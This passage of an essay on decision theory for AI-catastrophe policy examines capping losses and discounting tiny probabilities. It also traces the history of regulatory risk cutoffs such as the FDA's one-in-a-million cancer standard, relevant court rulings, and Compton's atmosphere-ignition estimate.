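The cap does not settle disputes about larger probabilities. In the earlier example with a prior of 1%, a response that removed one hundredth of the risk was worth $1 trillion if only present lives counted, so the shutdown failed the cost-benefit test. If the loss counts as ten times present lives, the same response is worth $10 trillion and the shutdown passes. The result changes when the multiple reaches three, so officials who choose the multiple after seeing the risk estimate are also choosing whether the shutdown passes.

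### What could justify the cap

A betting argument by McGee, presented in *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a post on bounded utility, gives some theoretical support for a limit. A casino offers an endless series of bets, each with an expected gain of 1 unit of utility. An agent who maximises expected utility takes them all, but can win only finitely many and is certain to lose overall. The casino needs prizes of unlimited value to do this, so it can't do it to an agent whose utility has a limit. However, no real government faces an infinite series of bets, and the argument doesn't show where the limit should be. A cap of 10³⁰ lives would be enough to avoid the casino's trap, but a minute probability of catastrophe could still justify the shutdown.

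The multiple of ten has no special justification either. Counting everyone in the world at the American value would give a multiple of about 24. Counting Americans now alive plus Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future people, discounted at 3% a year, would give about two. Ten lies between these figures, but neither calculation produces it. Weitzman's complaint that the answer depends on where one puts the limit fully applies here.

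A better argument for a multiple above one is that many people think extinction is worse than the deaths it involves. Jones's planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Jones acknowledges that many people see an important difference between the two, which could justify more caution. Using a multiple of ten means treating extinction as ten times as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. A government could ask citizens whether they agree, although their answers would probably vary with the wording of the question.

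### Gambling with very large losses

Beckstead and Thomas show that, under expected value theory, timidity about losses amounts to a lower limit on value. Capping how much a loss can count therefore leads to the extreme risk-taking they object to.

In the running example, no loss counts for more than 3.4 billion lives. Suppose the government must choose between two billion certain deaths and a gamble with a 50% chance of killing all eight billion people and a 50% chance of killing no one. The certain loss counts as two billion deaths, and the gamble counts as half of 3.4 billion, or 1.7 billion. Under this cap, the government should therefore gamble, even though doing so doubles the expected number of deaths and might kill everyone.

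This could matter for AI policy if officials fear a rival country as well as extinction. Suppose they regard a rival's permanent domination as bad enough to reach the cap, and think domination is certain unless they accelerate their own research. They would then accept a 99% chance of human extinction for a 1% chance of avoiding both outcomes. Without the cap, they could count extinction as much worse than domination and reject the gamble.

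A smooth limit reduces the problem. If n people die, the government could count the loss as

M × (1 − e^(−n/M))

with M equal to 3.4 billion. The deaths of all 340 million Americans would count as about 324 million, so smaller disasters would keep nearly their full weight. Four billion deaths would count as about 2.4 billion, and eight billion as about 3.1 billion, so the government would gain something by halving the toll of a disaster that would otherwise kill everyone. But the government would still prefer a 49% chance of eight billion deaths to two billion certain ones.

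None of this affects a response that changes only the probability of one catastrophe of fixed size. Its expected benefit is still the change in probability multiplied by the capped loss, and the government has no reason to gamble. The difficulty arises when officials compare disasters of different sizes. They could use uncapped death tolls for those comparisons, but they would then have two standards of value and no obvious rule for decisions that involve both the chance of a disaster and its size.

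Limits on value can also make distant events relevant. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians cannot quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a horrible past. If the past was good, the world is already close to the upper limit on value, and a modest benefit to everyone adds almost nothing. If the past was horrible, helping a few people adds much more. The utopians might therefore do better to choose a policy that helps a few people only if the conspiracy theory is true, even though the limit was supposed to discourage such long shots.

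The equivalent problem for losses is that past disasters could use up the cap, and new deaths would then hardly count. A government can prevent this by measuring each loss from the present. It must then decide what counts as a single loss, because eight billion deaths would count as 3.4 billion in one disaster but as 6.8 billion if split equally between two.

### Whether the cap wrongs future people

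With a cap at ten times present lives, all future people together can count for at most nine times the present American population, or about three billion lives. If there would be 10¹⁶ future people, each counts for about one three-millionth as much as an American alive today, and if there would be 10³⁰, each counts for far less. A longtermist can fairly object that a person does not become less important because many others will also exist.

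The best reply is that the cap describes whom a regulator serves, not how much people matter. A health ministry can spend its budget on its own citizens without implying that foreigners' lives are worth less. Similarly, a legislature can tell a regulator to count present citizens, with some extra weight for humanity's survival, and leave open the moral value of distant generations. Voters can later change the instruction. This fits Shulman and Thornley's view of what a democracy can base policy on, and it avoids the implausible claim that the ten-billionth death is not as bad as the first.

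The reply is weaker when the government helps to cause the harm. Most people think a country may spend more on its own citizens than on foreigners, but not that it may dump poison across the border whenever that benefits its citizens. A government that subsidises dangerous AI research is closer to the second case. The type of catastrophe also matters. Extinction would leave no future people to complain, and philosophers disagree about whether someone who never exists can be wronged. Permanent disempowerment could leave billions of people living under conditions they had no part in choosing, and they would have an ordinary complaint against those who allowed it.

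A regulator that serves present people must also count what AI could do for them. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people who already exist and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In his models, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. A reply in the paper's LessWrong discussion defends this focus on existing people only as one possible part of a wider moral view. Another comment, on a copy of the discussion, points out that governments usually take an even narrower view, since they care relatively little about people in other countries.

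The shutdown's $3 trillion cost leaves out such benefits. Suppose AI would halve a 1% annual death rate, and the shutdown would delay this by two years. About 3.4 million more Americans would die, a loss of $34 trillion at $10 million per life. The shutdown would then cost $37 trillion. Even with the cap at ten times present lives, it would have to lower the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 920 to justify that cost, instead of 1 in 11,000. AI may never improve health this much, but a one-in-ten chance that the shutdown would delay such an improvement would more than double the shutdown's expected cost.

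## Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

A cap on losses keeps even tiny probabilities in the calculation, whereas probability discounting treats those below some threshold as zero, or nearly zero. A one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction then counts for nothing, however large the loss. People do something like this every day. Martin Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, gives the example of driving to the shops for a missing ingredient without considering the chance of a fatal crash.

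### From Bernoulli to Monton

The idea began as an answer to the St Petersburg game and its infinite expected value. In 1714 the Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who devised the original version of the game, wrote that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and assumed to be zero", in the translation quoted by Wikipedia's *Nicolausian discounting*. Without the longest runs of tails, the game has a modest finite value. Bernoulli saw that someone would have to decide how small is small enough, and Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, lists three later answers:

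| Author | Threshold | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon, an eighteenth-century naturalist | 1 in 10,000 | The chance that a 56-year-old man dies within a day |
| Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician | 1 in 144,768 | The difference between a 47-year-old's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's |
| Bradley Monton, a present-day philosopher | About 1 in 2 quadrillion | The chance of 50 tails in a row |

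The highest of these thresholds is about 200 billion times the lowest. In the running example, Buffon's threshold would rule out a training hold that lowered the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 20,000, although the reduction is worth $170 billion and the hold costs $100 billion. Monton's would hardly restrain anyone, because with 10¹⁶ future lives in the calculation, the shutdown breaks even at a probability of 1 in 33 billion, about 60,000 times his threshold.

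Monton thinks each person may choose their own threshold, within reason. Kosonen doubts that this freedom is appropriate in ethics, where the question is which option is better, not what one person prefers. The same doubt applies to officials, because they choose for everyone else.

Monton argues that people should discount small probabilities because they live only once. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* illustrates this with a choice between $990 for certain and a gamble that pays $1 million with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and otherwise loses $10. The gamble's expected value is higher by one cent. Over millions of rounds, the rare wins would make up for the losses, but someone who can play only once will almost certainly lose.

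Another philosopher, Nicholas Smith, makes the weaker claim that people may ignore tiny probabilities but don't have to. He compares decision theory to carpentry. A plan for a board 10.5 cm wide allows an error of perhaps 2 mm, and he thinks a theory of practical decisions should have a similar tolerance. Rethink Priorities worries that Smith assumes what he needs to prove. A carpenter can ignore 2 mm because the fittings work anyway, but a government that ignores a small chance of catastrophe may fail to prevent one.

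### Dropping unlikely outcomes

The simplest version, which Kosonen calls naive discounting, has four steps:

1. List the possible outcomes of an option and their probabilities.
2. Drop every outcome whose probability is below the threshold.
3. Scale up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. Choose the option with the highest expected utility.

The result depends on how finely someone divides the outcomes in the first step. Suppose the threshold is 10⁻⁶, and officials estimate a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe, spread evenly over the next ten years.

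| How officials list the outcomes | Number of outcomes | Probability of each | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe within ten years | 1 | 1% | Counted |
| Catastrophe in a particular year | 10 | 0.1% | Counted |
| Catastrophe on a particular day | 3,650 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | Counted |
| Catastrophe in a particular hour | 87,600 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | Dropped |

The total risk is 1% in every row, but in the last row all of it is ignored. Listing catastrophes by the hour would be bad faith, but more natural divisions have the same effect. In an example of Martin Smith's, a wall has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing asbestos, which is equally likely to be blue or brown. With a threshold of 1 in 15,000, a householder must consider the danger before drilling if they list "asbestos", but may ignore it if they list "blue asbestos" and "brown asbestos" separately. A developer could similarly bring an AI risk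 below the threshold by reporting it separately for each model and each kind of failure.

Using the finest possible list of outcomes doesn't help, because then every outcome falls below the threshold, including the harmless ones, and no probabilities remain to scale up. Treating equally good outcomes as one is more promising, but it still splits the catastrophe into separate outcomes, because extinction on one day is very slightly worse than extinction on the next.

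Naive discounting also gives people no reason to improve a chance that falls below the threshold, even when the improvement is free. Rethink Priorities imag
ines two equally priced missile launchers for use against an approaching asteroid. One has a 1 in 1 billion chance of success, and the other has half that chance. Someone who ignores probabilities below 1 in 100 million has no reason to prefer the better one. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that people who exclude a possibility also stop caring how bad it would be.

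Small probabilities could be allowed to break ties, but Kosonen shows that this is not enough. Take a threshold of 3% and two gambles that differ in only one column:

| | 49% chance | 1% chance | 1% chance | 49% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Second gamble | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

The second gamble never pays less than the first and sometimes pays more. But the chance of winning $100 is below the threshold in both, so the rule ignores it. That leaves the first gamble with a 50/99 chance of $10, worth $5.05, and the second with a 49/98 chance, worth $5.00. The rule therefore favours the first gamble, which is plainly worse.

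### Dropping unlikely states of the world

State discounting ignores unlikely states, the ways the world might be that the decision-maker does not control. Three states matter for a response to an acceleration warning: the catastrophe happens whatever the government does, it happens unless the government responds, or it does not happen either way. The probability of the second state is the incremental probability, so state discounting is the natural form for a rule under which governments ignore very small changes in risk.

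Suppose that the reporting duty would lower the probability of catastrophe by 5 × 10⁻⁷. Its expected benefit is

5 × 10⁻⁷ × $3.4 quadrillion = $1.7 billion

or $700 million more than it costs. With a threshold of 10⁻⁶, the government drops the only state in which the duty makes a difference. In the other two, the duty costs $1 billion and achieves nothing, so the government rejects it. It would do so even if the overall risk of catastrophe were 10%.

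State discounting can also produce cycles. Kosonen describes a machine that picks a number from 1 to 100, and three gambles on the result:

| | Number 1 | Number 2 | Numbers 3 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| B | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| C | $1,000 | $1 | $1 |

Suppose that a player ignores states with a probability below 2%, and treats two numbers as one state if they lead to the same results. When the player compares A with B, numbers 1 and 2 form a single state with a probability of 2%, which is kept, so A has an expected value of $20 against $10 for B. When the player compares B with C, number 1 is a separate state with a probability of 1% and is ignored, so B has the higher expected value. When the player compares C with A, numbers 1 and 2 are separate states and both are ignored, so C has an expected value of $1 and A has none. The player therefore prefers A to B,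 B to C and C to A.

If the player compares all three gambles at once, B comes out best, but removing C makes A the best. In the same way, adding a hopeless proposal could change which of a government's serious options looks best. Comparing each option separately with doing nothing, as cost-benefit analyses usually do, removes this problem but again favours the worse of the two gambles in the earlier table.

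### Cutting off the tails

Tail discounting ranks an option's possible outcomes from worst to best, removes a slice of probability equal to the threshold from each end, and scales up the remaining probabilities. Splitting an outcome doesn't change the result, because the pieces stay together in the ranking. If small probabilities are used as tie-breakers, tail discounting also picks the better of the two gambles.

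Kosonen points out that whether tail discounting ignores extinction depends on the total probability of all outcomes at least as bad, not just on how terrible extinction is. If extinction is the worst possible outcome and its total probability is above the threshold, only part of that probability is ignored. If even worse futures, such as those with immense suffering, are likely enough, extinction is no longer in the tail and stays in the calculation even if its own probability is below the threshold.

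With a 1% risk of catastrophe and a threshold of 10⁻⁶, tail discounting leaves a risk of about 0.9999%, so a reporting duty that lowers the risk by 5 × 10⁻⁷ still counts almost in full. Officials would reject this duty if they applied the threshold to states but approve it if they applied the threshold to tails, so a regulator that publishes only the number has not explained how it will decide.

Tail discounting gives little protection against fanaticism if it keeps extinction in the calculation. Once officials accept that the risk is 1%, a measure that lowers it by one in ten billion also counts. Discounting might exclude the most populous futures, which would reduce the estimated loss. Kosonen says these could include futures with space settlement or digital minds, but argues that plenty of people would remain. If 11 billion people at a time live for 80 years each, a further million years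 on Earth would bring about 140 trillion lives. At $10 million a life, a one-in-ten-billion reduction in the risk of losing them is worth $140 billion, enough to justify the training hold.

Pascal's mugger also benefits, because someone who gives heaven a reasonable probability cannot dismiss the mugger's promise as a tail outcome. Other outcomes just as good are likely enough to count. A variant that ranks changes from the status quo instead of final outcomes would exclude the mugger's promise, but it would also exclude the benefit of the reporting duty.

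Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that any precise procedure for deciding which small probabilities to ignore, including tail discounting, either delivers fanatical verdicts as bad as those of expected value theory or leads to cyclic preferences. Anyone who discounts small probabilities needs such a procedure because in some lotteries, such as a draw with ten million tickets and a different prize for each, every outcome is improbable and none deserves to be ignored. The procedure has to distinguish these lotteries from Pascal's mugging. Kosonen's examples illustrate both problems, the first with an agent who pays the mugger and the second with cyclic preferences between A, B and C. Cyclic preferences are probably the worse problem for a public body that has to explain its choices.

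### Paying to give up a choice

Kosonen shows another flaw in tail discounting with a money pump, a series of trades that leaves someone with a sure loss. The money pump works because tail discounting violates the independence axiom, which requires a preference between two options to stay the same when both are mixed with the same third option.

Getting nothing is clearly better than tossing a coin to win $1 or lose $1 million. Suppose a person has only a 2% chance of facing this choice and otherwise gets $1. If she plans to toss the coin, her overall chance of losing $1 million is 1%. Tail discounting with a threshold of 1% removes that loss, so the plan is valued at $1. The plan to take nothing is valued at only about $0.99, so the coin toss looks better, however large the possible loss.

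The money pump then works as follows:

1. The person starts with the coin toss if the 2% event happens and $1 if it does not.
2. She knows that if the event happens, a trader will offer to take the coin toss off her hands for free, and that she will accept.
3. Viewed from the start, that later swap makes her prospects worse, so she pays the trader a small fee for the same arrangement without the swap.
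4. She now holds what she started with, minus the fee. She could have kept it for nothing by refusing both trades.

A government that reasoned like this might pay to abolish an agency's power to stop a dangerous training run. Everyone agrees that the agency should use the power if the need arises, but the need is so unlikely to arise that the probability of disaster falls below the threshold.

The person could avoid the fee by sticking to a plan. But she would then have to go through with the coin toss after the 2% event had happened, with a 50% chance of losing $1 million, and Kosonen thinks no reasonable view recommends this. Kosonen's *Probability discounting and money pumps* (2024) also traces the vulnerability to another axiom, continuity, which is roughly the principle that a small enough chance of something worse should never reverse a preference. Fanatics face a similar problem, because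 people with unbounded utilities are vulnerable to other money pumps.

### How small risks add up

The government in the running example loses $700 million in expected net benefits by applying its threshold and rejecting the reporting duty. That loss may be tolerable for the sake of a simple rule. But suppose the government faces a thousand separate AI hazards, each with a $1 billion remedy that would lower the probability of catastrophe by 5 × 10⁻⁷. Together the remedies would cost $1 trillion and lower the probability by about 5 × 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 2,000, which is worth $1.7 trillion. A government that checks the remedies one at a time against a threshold of 10⁻⁶ rejects them all, although their combined effect is 500 times the threshold.

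Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, turn this into a general objection. A regulator has to apply a threshold either to each risk separately or to all its risks together. If it applies the threshold to each risk separately, it may ignore harm that is certain to happen, such as someone's death. Suppose a pollutant gives each of 340 million Americans a 5 × 10⁻⁷ chance of dying. Each person's risk is below one in a million, but about 170 people will die.

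If the regulator looks at all risks together, it must first estimate every small risk to find the total, which is the work the threshold was meant to save. The total will also usually be too large to ignore. Stefánsson and Lundgren argue that ordinary people and institutions, with limited time and information, cannot use such a rule, and that a threshold therefore has no place in a theory of how people ought to decide. Aven and Seif defended the principle as "meaningful and useful" for handling risk in practice, and Stefánsson and Lundgren's *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (2022) replied by clarifying the original argument. A rough filter for deciding which risks to examine first can survive their objection, but a rule that permanently dismisses a risk is much harder to defend.

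A middle course is to judge small risks together. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers why people wear seatbelts when the danger on any one trip is minute. It suggests that they adopt a policy based on their lifetime odds of dying in a car crash, which are about 1 in 100, instead of deciding afresh on every drive. A government could likewise judge its AI measures as a whole instead of one by one.

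Grouping also helps with a case that Rethink Priorities takes from the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell. An asteroid is about to end all life on Earth, and a billion people could each launch a missile with a 1 in 1 billion chance of deflecting it. If the chances are independent, the missiles together have about a 63% chance of success. But if everyone ignores chances below 1 in 100 million, nobody launches. Kosonen proposes that each person ask whether the group has a real chance of making a difference. She notes that people who discount small probabilities can then no longer dismiss work on existential risk by saying that one person's contribution is too small to matter.

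A government is already a group in this sense, so the remedy suits it well. But someone still has to decide which measures to group together, and over how many years. A critic of the reporting duty would assess it alone, while a supporter would assess it with the other 999 measures. Unless the government fixes the grouping in advance, for example with a yearly risk budget, the dispute over how to divide outcomes becomes a dispute over how to divide policies.

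### Ignoring the abnormal instead of the improbable

Martin Smith keeps the idea of a threshold but applies it to something other than probability. He begins with an example in which a friend has a headache. Most people would drive to a pharmacy for painkillers, although the trip carries a minute risk of killing someone. But they would not get the painkillers by entering an innocent person in a lottery in which one ticket means death, even if there were so many tickets that the lottery was safer than the drive. Under a rule that ignores tiny probabilities, both risks count as zero, so the lottery would be the better choice if its painkillers were slightly cheaper.

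He argues that a death on the road would be abnormal and would need a special explanation, such as brake failure or a driver losing consciousness. The draw of a particular ticket needs no special explanation, because some ticket had to come up. He therefore proposes to ignore outcomes that are too abnormal and weight the rest by their probabilities as usual.

This rule handles the asbestos case much better. "Blue or brown asbestos" is exactly as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two, so if asbestos counts, at least one kind must count. Splitting outcomes can still change the calculation a little, but Martin Smith proves that the results stabilize once the list of outcomes is detailed enough.

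For AI, officials would ask whether a loss of control would need a special explanation, given their evidence. Before any warning, they might think that only a bizarre chain of accidents could cause one. After strong evidence that AI systems were building successors that nobody could fully check, they might think a loss of control would need very little explanation. Officials could then take catastrophe into account after a warning without anyone agreeing on its probability. This is appealing because the probabilities are so disputed, but people who disagree about how likely a disaster is will probably also disagree about whether it would be abnormal.

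Small risks can add up to a probable outcome that is still abnormal. Martin Smith describes a damaged building whose roof rests on 20 supports and collapses if any one of them fails. If each support had a 5% chance of failing, independently of the others, the roof would have a 64% chance of collapsing. Yet if the failure of each support would be abnormal, so would the collapse, and his rule could permit a resident to ignore the risk. Smith leaves this problem open. It is serious for safety regulators because reactor meltdowns and dam failures are highly abnormal, and agencies exist largely to prevent such events.

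### Rounding down what nobody can measure

One reader of *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, an interview with Kosonen, recalls believing as a child that accidentally breaking an atom would cause a nuclear explosion. The reader says that without some way of discounting small probabilities, it would have been sensible to avoid moving. People are bad at assigning very small probabilities, so ignoring them can be a good rule of thumb.

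Rethink Priorities develop this thought into a more careful defence, which distinguishes known chances from guesses about how the world works. A roulette player knows that the ball has a 1 in 38 chance of landing on 12, but nobody knows the chance that Pascal's mugger is honest. Suppose a second mugger might appear and offer twice as much to anyone who refused the first. On their numbers, whether to pay the first mugger then depends on whether the chance of meeting the second is above 1 in 2 billion, and no evidence could settle that.

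On this view, the threshold lies wherever people can no longer distinguish between probabilities using the evidence they have, just as they cannot distinguish 10.4 cm from 10.6 cm using a ruler marked only in centimetres. Someone may treat 0.00001 as zero for the same reason that they may treat 0.50001 as 0.5. Setting the threshold this way makes it less arbitrary. The principles of rational choice also stay the same below the threshold, although people can no longer follow them.

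Rethink Priorities admit that their defence looks weakest when a single unlikely event matters. Suppose officials can say only that the reporting duty would lower the risk of catastrophe by somewhere between zero and 10⁻⁶. The duty breaks even at a reduction of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, which is inside that range. Rounding down to zero would mean rejecting the duty because of a gap in the evidence. Rethink Priorities reply that officials may act on any figure in the range and should consider which mistake would be worse. A useless reporting duty wastes $1 billion, while rejecting a useful one could forgo benefits of up to $3.4 billion, so there is a fair case for using the top of the range.

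Rounding tiny probabilities down to zero makes more sense when an action has a tiny chance of doing great harm as well as a tiny chance of doing great good. The asteroid missile might save humanity, or terrorists might steal it and use it to steer an asteroid towards Earth. A shutdown resembles the missile more than a reporting duty does, because it could lower the risk or push research towards less careful developers. If the evidence cannot show which effect is larger, officials have a good reason not to justify the shutdown by a supposed one-in-a-billion chance of benefit.

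The drawback is that weaker evidence allows larger risks to be rounded down to zero. A government that treated the wide spread of forecasts about AI as the limit of its evidence might ignore a risk of 1 in 1,000, and the public would then get less protection from a new technology the less anyone understood it. Rethink Priorities mention a gentler method, a Bayesian adjustment, which moves a poorly supported estimate towards what was plausible beforehand. This can reduce the probability of a wild claim almost to zero, but it still gives some weight to a real risk with thin evidence.

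## How regulators have set probability cutoffs

American safety agencies have used probability thresholds for about fifty years. The most familiar is a one-in-a-million chance of getting cancer over a lifetime, which agencies have applied to food, air and polluted land. This threshold developed from a number that two scientists assumed so that they could do a calculation.

### How one in a million became a standard

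In 1958 the U.S. Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals, however small the dose. The next year, inspectors found traces of a cancer-causing weedkiller in cranberries shortly before Thanksgiving. The scare nearly ruined the industry, according to *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (Kelly, 1991), and the government asked the National Cancer Institute what amounts of such substances were safe.

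Nathan Mantel and Ray Bryan, two of the institute's scientists, were working out how many laboratory animals a safety test needs. The answer depends on what "safe" means, so Mantel and Bryan (1961) defined "virtual safety" as a risk of 1 in 100 million. They gave no derivation for this number. Kelly reports that when someone later asked Mantel where it came from, he said they had "pulled it out of a hat".

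The FDA needed a risk cutoff because of an exception Congress made in 1962, which let farmers give cattle a carcinogenic drug, such as the growth promoter DES, if approved tests found no residue in the meat. *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* (Cooper 1985), by the agency's former chief counsel, explains that no chemical test can prove that a substance is completely absent. The FDA therefore had to decide how sensitive a test must be. It chose to require one that could detect any residue large enough to matter to health, so it had to decide how large a risk matters.

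In 1973 the FDA proposed Mantel and Bryan's cutoff of 1 in 100 million, which it called arbitrary but conservative. In February 1977 it raised the figure to 1 in a million. *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings, 1973 → 1977 → 1979* quotes its reasons from the official notices. The FDA thought the stricter figure would limit the use of these drugs with little benefit to public health. It wanted the highest level that would not significantly increase the risk of cancer, so that farmers could use the products Congress had meant to allow. Outsiders had suggested figures from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100 million. The agency found it difficult to choose between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, and chose the more cautious figure.

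The FDA also noted that the average risk of dying in a car accident was about 1 in 4,000 a year. But it was comparing this yearly risk with a lifetime one. The car risk over 70 years is about 1 in 60, which would have supported the agency's point more strongly.

The FDA issued the rule as final in 1977, proposed it again in 1979 and was still revising it when Cooper wrote in 1985. It published the final rule, "Sensitivity of the Method," in December 1987. By then officials had grown used to the figure and had relied on it in other decisions, including one to allow a lead compound in hair dye.

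Kelly, a toxicology consultant, objects that regulators changed the meaning of the one-in-a-million figure as its use spread. The FDA had treated a risk that small as "essentially zero" and saw no need to look further below that level. Later officials often treated it as the largest risk they could accept, even for waste sites that cost millions of dollars to clean up. She compares this to deciding that a car moving at one mile per hour is practically stationary and then making that the speed limit. When she telephoned the agencies that used the figure, nobody could tell her where it came from. She also complains that the FDA received only two comments on it, but the agency's 1979 notice mentions many, so there may have been more debate than she allows.

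These two uses of the number lead to different decisions in the running example. Suppose a shutdown would remove a 1 in 500,000 risk of catastrophe. If 1 in a million is a screening level, the risk is large enough to analyze, but the shutdown fails the analysis because it costs $3 trillion and has an expected benefit of $6.8 billion. If 1 in a million is the highest risk the government may tolerate, the government has to remove the risk despite that cost.

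### Other agencies, other units

Cutoffs that look alike can measure different things. The table below draws on Adler's *Why De Minimis?* (2007) and the National Academies' *Review of Acceptable Cancer Risk Levels*. Its last column assumes that risk is spread evenly over a 70-year life or a 45-year working life.

| Regulator or rule | Cutoff | What it measures | Equivalent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
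| FDA, residues of animal drugs | 1 in 1 million | Extra lifetime risk of cancer | 1 in 70 million |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), air pollutants | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1 million | Extra lifetime risk of cancer | 1 in 700,000 to 1 in 70 million |
| Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) | About 1 in 1,000 | Extra risk of cancer from a working life of exposure | 1 in 45,000 |
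| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 1 in 2 million | A neighbour's yearly risk of prompt death from a reactor accident | 1 in 2 million |
| 100-year flood | 1 in 100 | Yearly chance of a flood at least that large | 1 in 100 |

Over a 70-year lifetime, the nuclear goal is about 35 times looser than the FDA's rule. Its stated probability is half the FDA's, but it applies to each year, so it adds up to about 1 in 29,000 over 70 years. The name "100-year flood" is also misleading, because a family that lives on the edge of such a flood zone for 30 years has a 26% chance of seeing at least one.

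Regulators set some of these numbers by comparing them with risks that people already run. The nuclear commission decided that reactor accidents should add no more than a thousandth to the risk of prompt death that Americans face from all other accidents. That risk is about 1 in 2,000 a year, so the limit is 1 in 2 million a year. For radiation at work, the EPA and the nuclear commission looked at death rates in ordinary jobs. At mid-1980s rates, about 2.9 in 1,000 workers would die from their work over a 45-year career, with much higher rates in mining. The National Academies add that workers are paid for the risks they take, while people who live near a chemical plant may receive no compensation.

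Agencies often tolerate more risk than their cutoffs suggest. One review cited by the National Academies found that 70% of regulated carcinogens still carried a lifetime risk above 1 in a million after regulation, and 30% carried a risk above 1 in 10,000. OSHA's limit for acrylonitrile, a chemical used in plastics, left workers with an estimated risk of 39 in 1,000, largely because stricter limits were not technically feasible. Officials also consider how many people are exposed. They accepted a risk of 1 in 1,000 for the people most exposed to benzene from some sources because they expected few extra cancers in the whole population.

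### What courts have allowed

American courts have generally let agencies ignore small risks when the law asks for safety, but not when it imposes an outright ban.

*If Cumulative Risk Assessment Is the Answer, What Is the Question?* recounts that OSHA used to reduce workplace carcinogens as far as technology permitted, without first considering whether existing levels were dangerous. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down its limit on benzene for that reason. OSHA could regulate only if it found that benzene posed a significant risk, because a "safe" workplace need not be free of all risk. In the main opinion, a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly insignificant, while a reasonable person might well consider a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying from regularly breathing gasoline vapour significant. The Court left OSHA to decide where between those two levels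 a risk becomes significant.

The Supreme Court's two examples differ by a factor of a million, but they seem to use different units, since the first is the risk of a single drink. Someone who took eight drinks a day for 70 years would face a total risk of about 1 in 5,000.

The Clean Air Act required the EPA to protect people from hazardous pollutants with an ample margin of safety. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could not consider cost when deciding what was safe, but could when deciding how large a margin to add. The EPA responded with a policy that a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person might be acceptable, and that the margin of safety should then reduce the risk to 1 in a million for as many people as possible. The agency refused to treat either number as a universal limit.

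The Delaney Clause left much less room. In 1979 a court suggested that the FDA could disregard tiny amounts of a chemical that might migrate from a plastic bottle into a drink, and the agency began to read a general exception for trivial risks into the law. It then approved two colourings that caused cancer in animals, one of which it estimated to carry a lifetime risk of 1 in 19 billion. In 1987 the same court overruled the agency because Congress had banned carcinogenic colourings, however small the risk. Another court ruled the same way on pesticides in 1992. *The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection* (1995), from the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, applied similar logic to meat. If a test finds a residue, the FDA cannot declare that there is none merely because the risk is insignificant.

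Turner (2011) concludes that the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 replaced the ban on pesticide residues in processed food with a cancer risk limit of one in a million, and applied the same limit to raw food.

A legislature that wants officials to ignore very small chances of an AI catastrophe would do well to say so in the statute. If it banned any system that could cause a catastrophe, a court might require officials to enforce the ban even when the chance was one in a trillion.

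### From separate risks to a shared one

Apart from the flood cutoff, all of these cutoffs limit the risk to one person and don't account for whether people would die separately or together.

If a pollutant gave each of the world's 8 billion people an independent one-in-a-million chance of dying, the expected number of deaths would be 8,000, and the actual number would almost certainly fall between 7,700 and 8,300. If AI had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone at once, each person's risk and the expected number of deaths would be the same. But the actual number would almost certainly be zero, and the only other possibility would be 8 billion.

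A cutoff for individual risk treats these two situations the same, as does a calculation of expected deaths, but a regulator would have to manage them differently. The pollutant causes a steady stream of deaths that epidemiologists can count, so if the original estimate was ten times too low, they might discover the mistake and the regulator could tighten the rule. The shared risk would kill everyone exposed at once, leaving nobody to compensate and no earlier deaths to reveal an error in the estimate. Even a century without a catastrophe would hardly help a regulator tell a yearly risk of 1 in a million from one of 1 in 100,000.

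Regulators also have a procedure for estimating cancer risk. They give animals large doses of a substance, fit a curve to the results and extend it down to the doses that people receive, using assumptions that usually err toward overstating the danger. The estimate may be poor, but other scientists can repeat the steps and dispute a particular one. Nobody has an equivalent procedure for estimating the chance that faster AI research ends in catastrophe, so an AI law with a "one in a million" cutoff would lack the method that gives the number meaning.

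The number of people exposed also matters. Many cancer rules protect the most exposed person, who may live beside a factory fence, while most other people face much less danger. An existential catastrophe would expose everyone fully. A one-in-a-million risk that is acceptable for a few hundred people near a factory may not be acceptable for everyone in the world.

### Particle colliders

Decades before AI researchers faced a similar problem, scientists on the American atomic bomb project in the 1940s considered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said later that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that calculations put it slightly lower. With about 2.3 billion people alive at the time, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone is an expected loss of roughly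 7,000 lives. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, doubts that any calculation could have produced Compton's figure. Hans Bethe, one of the project's leading physicists, thought Compton had made it up and that it was far too large.

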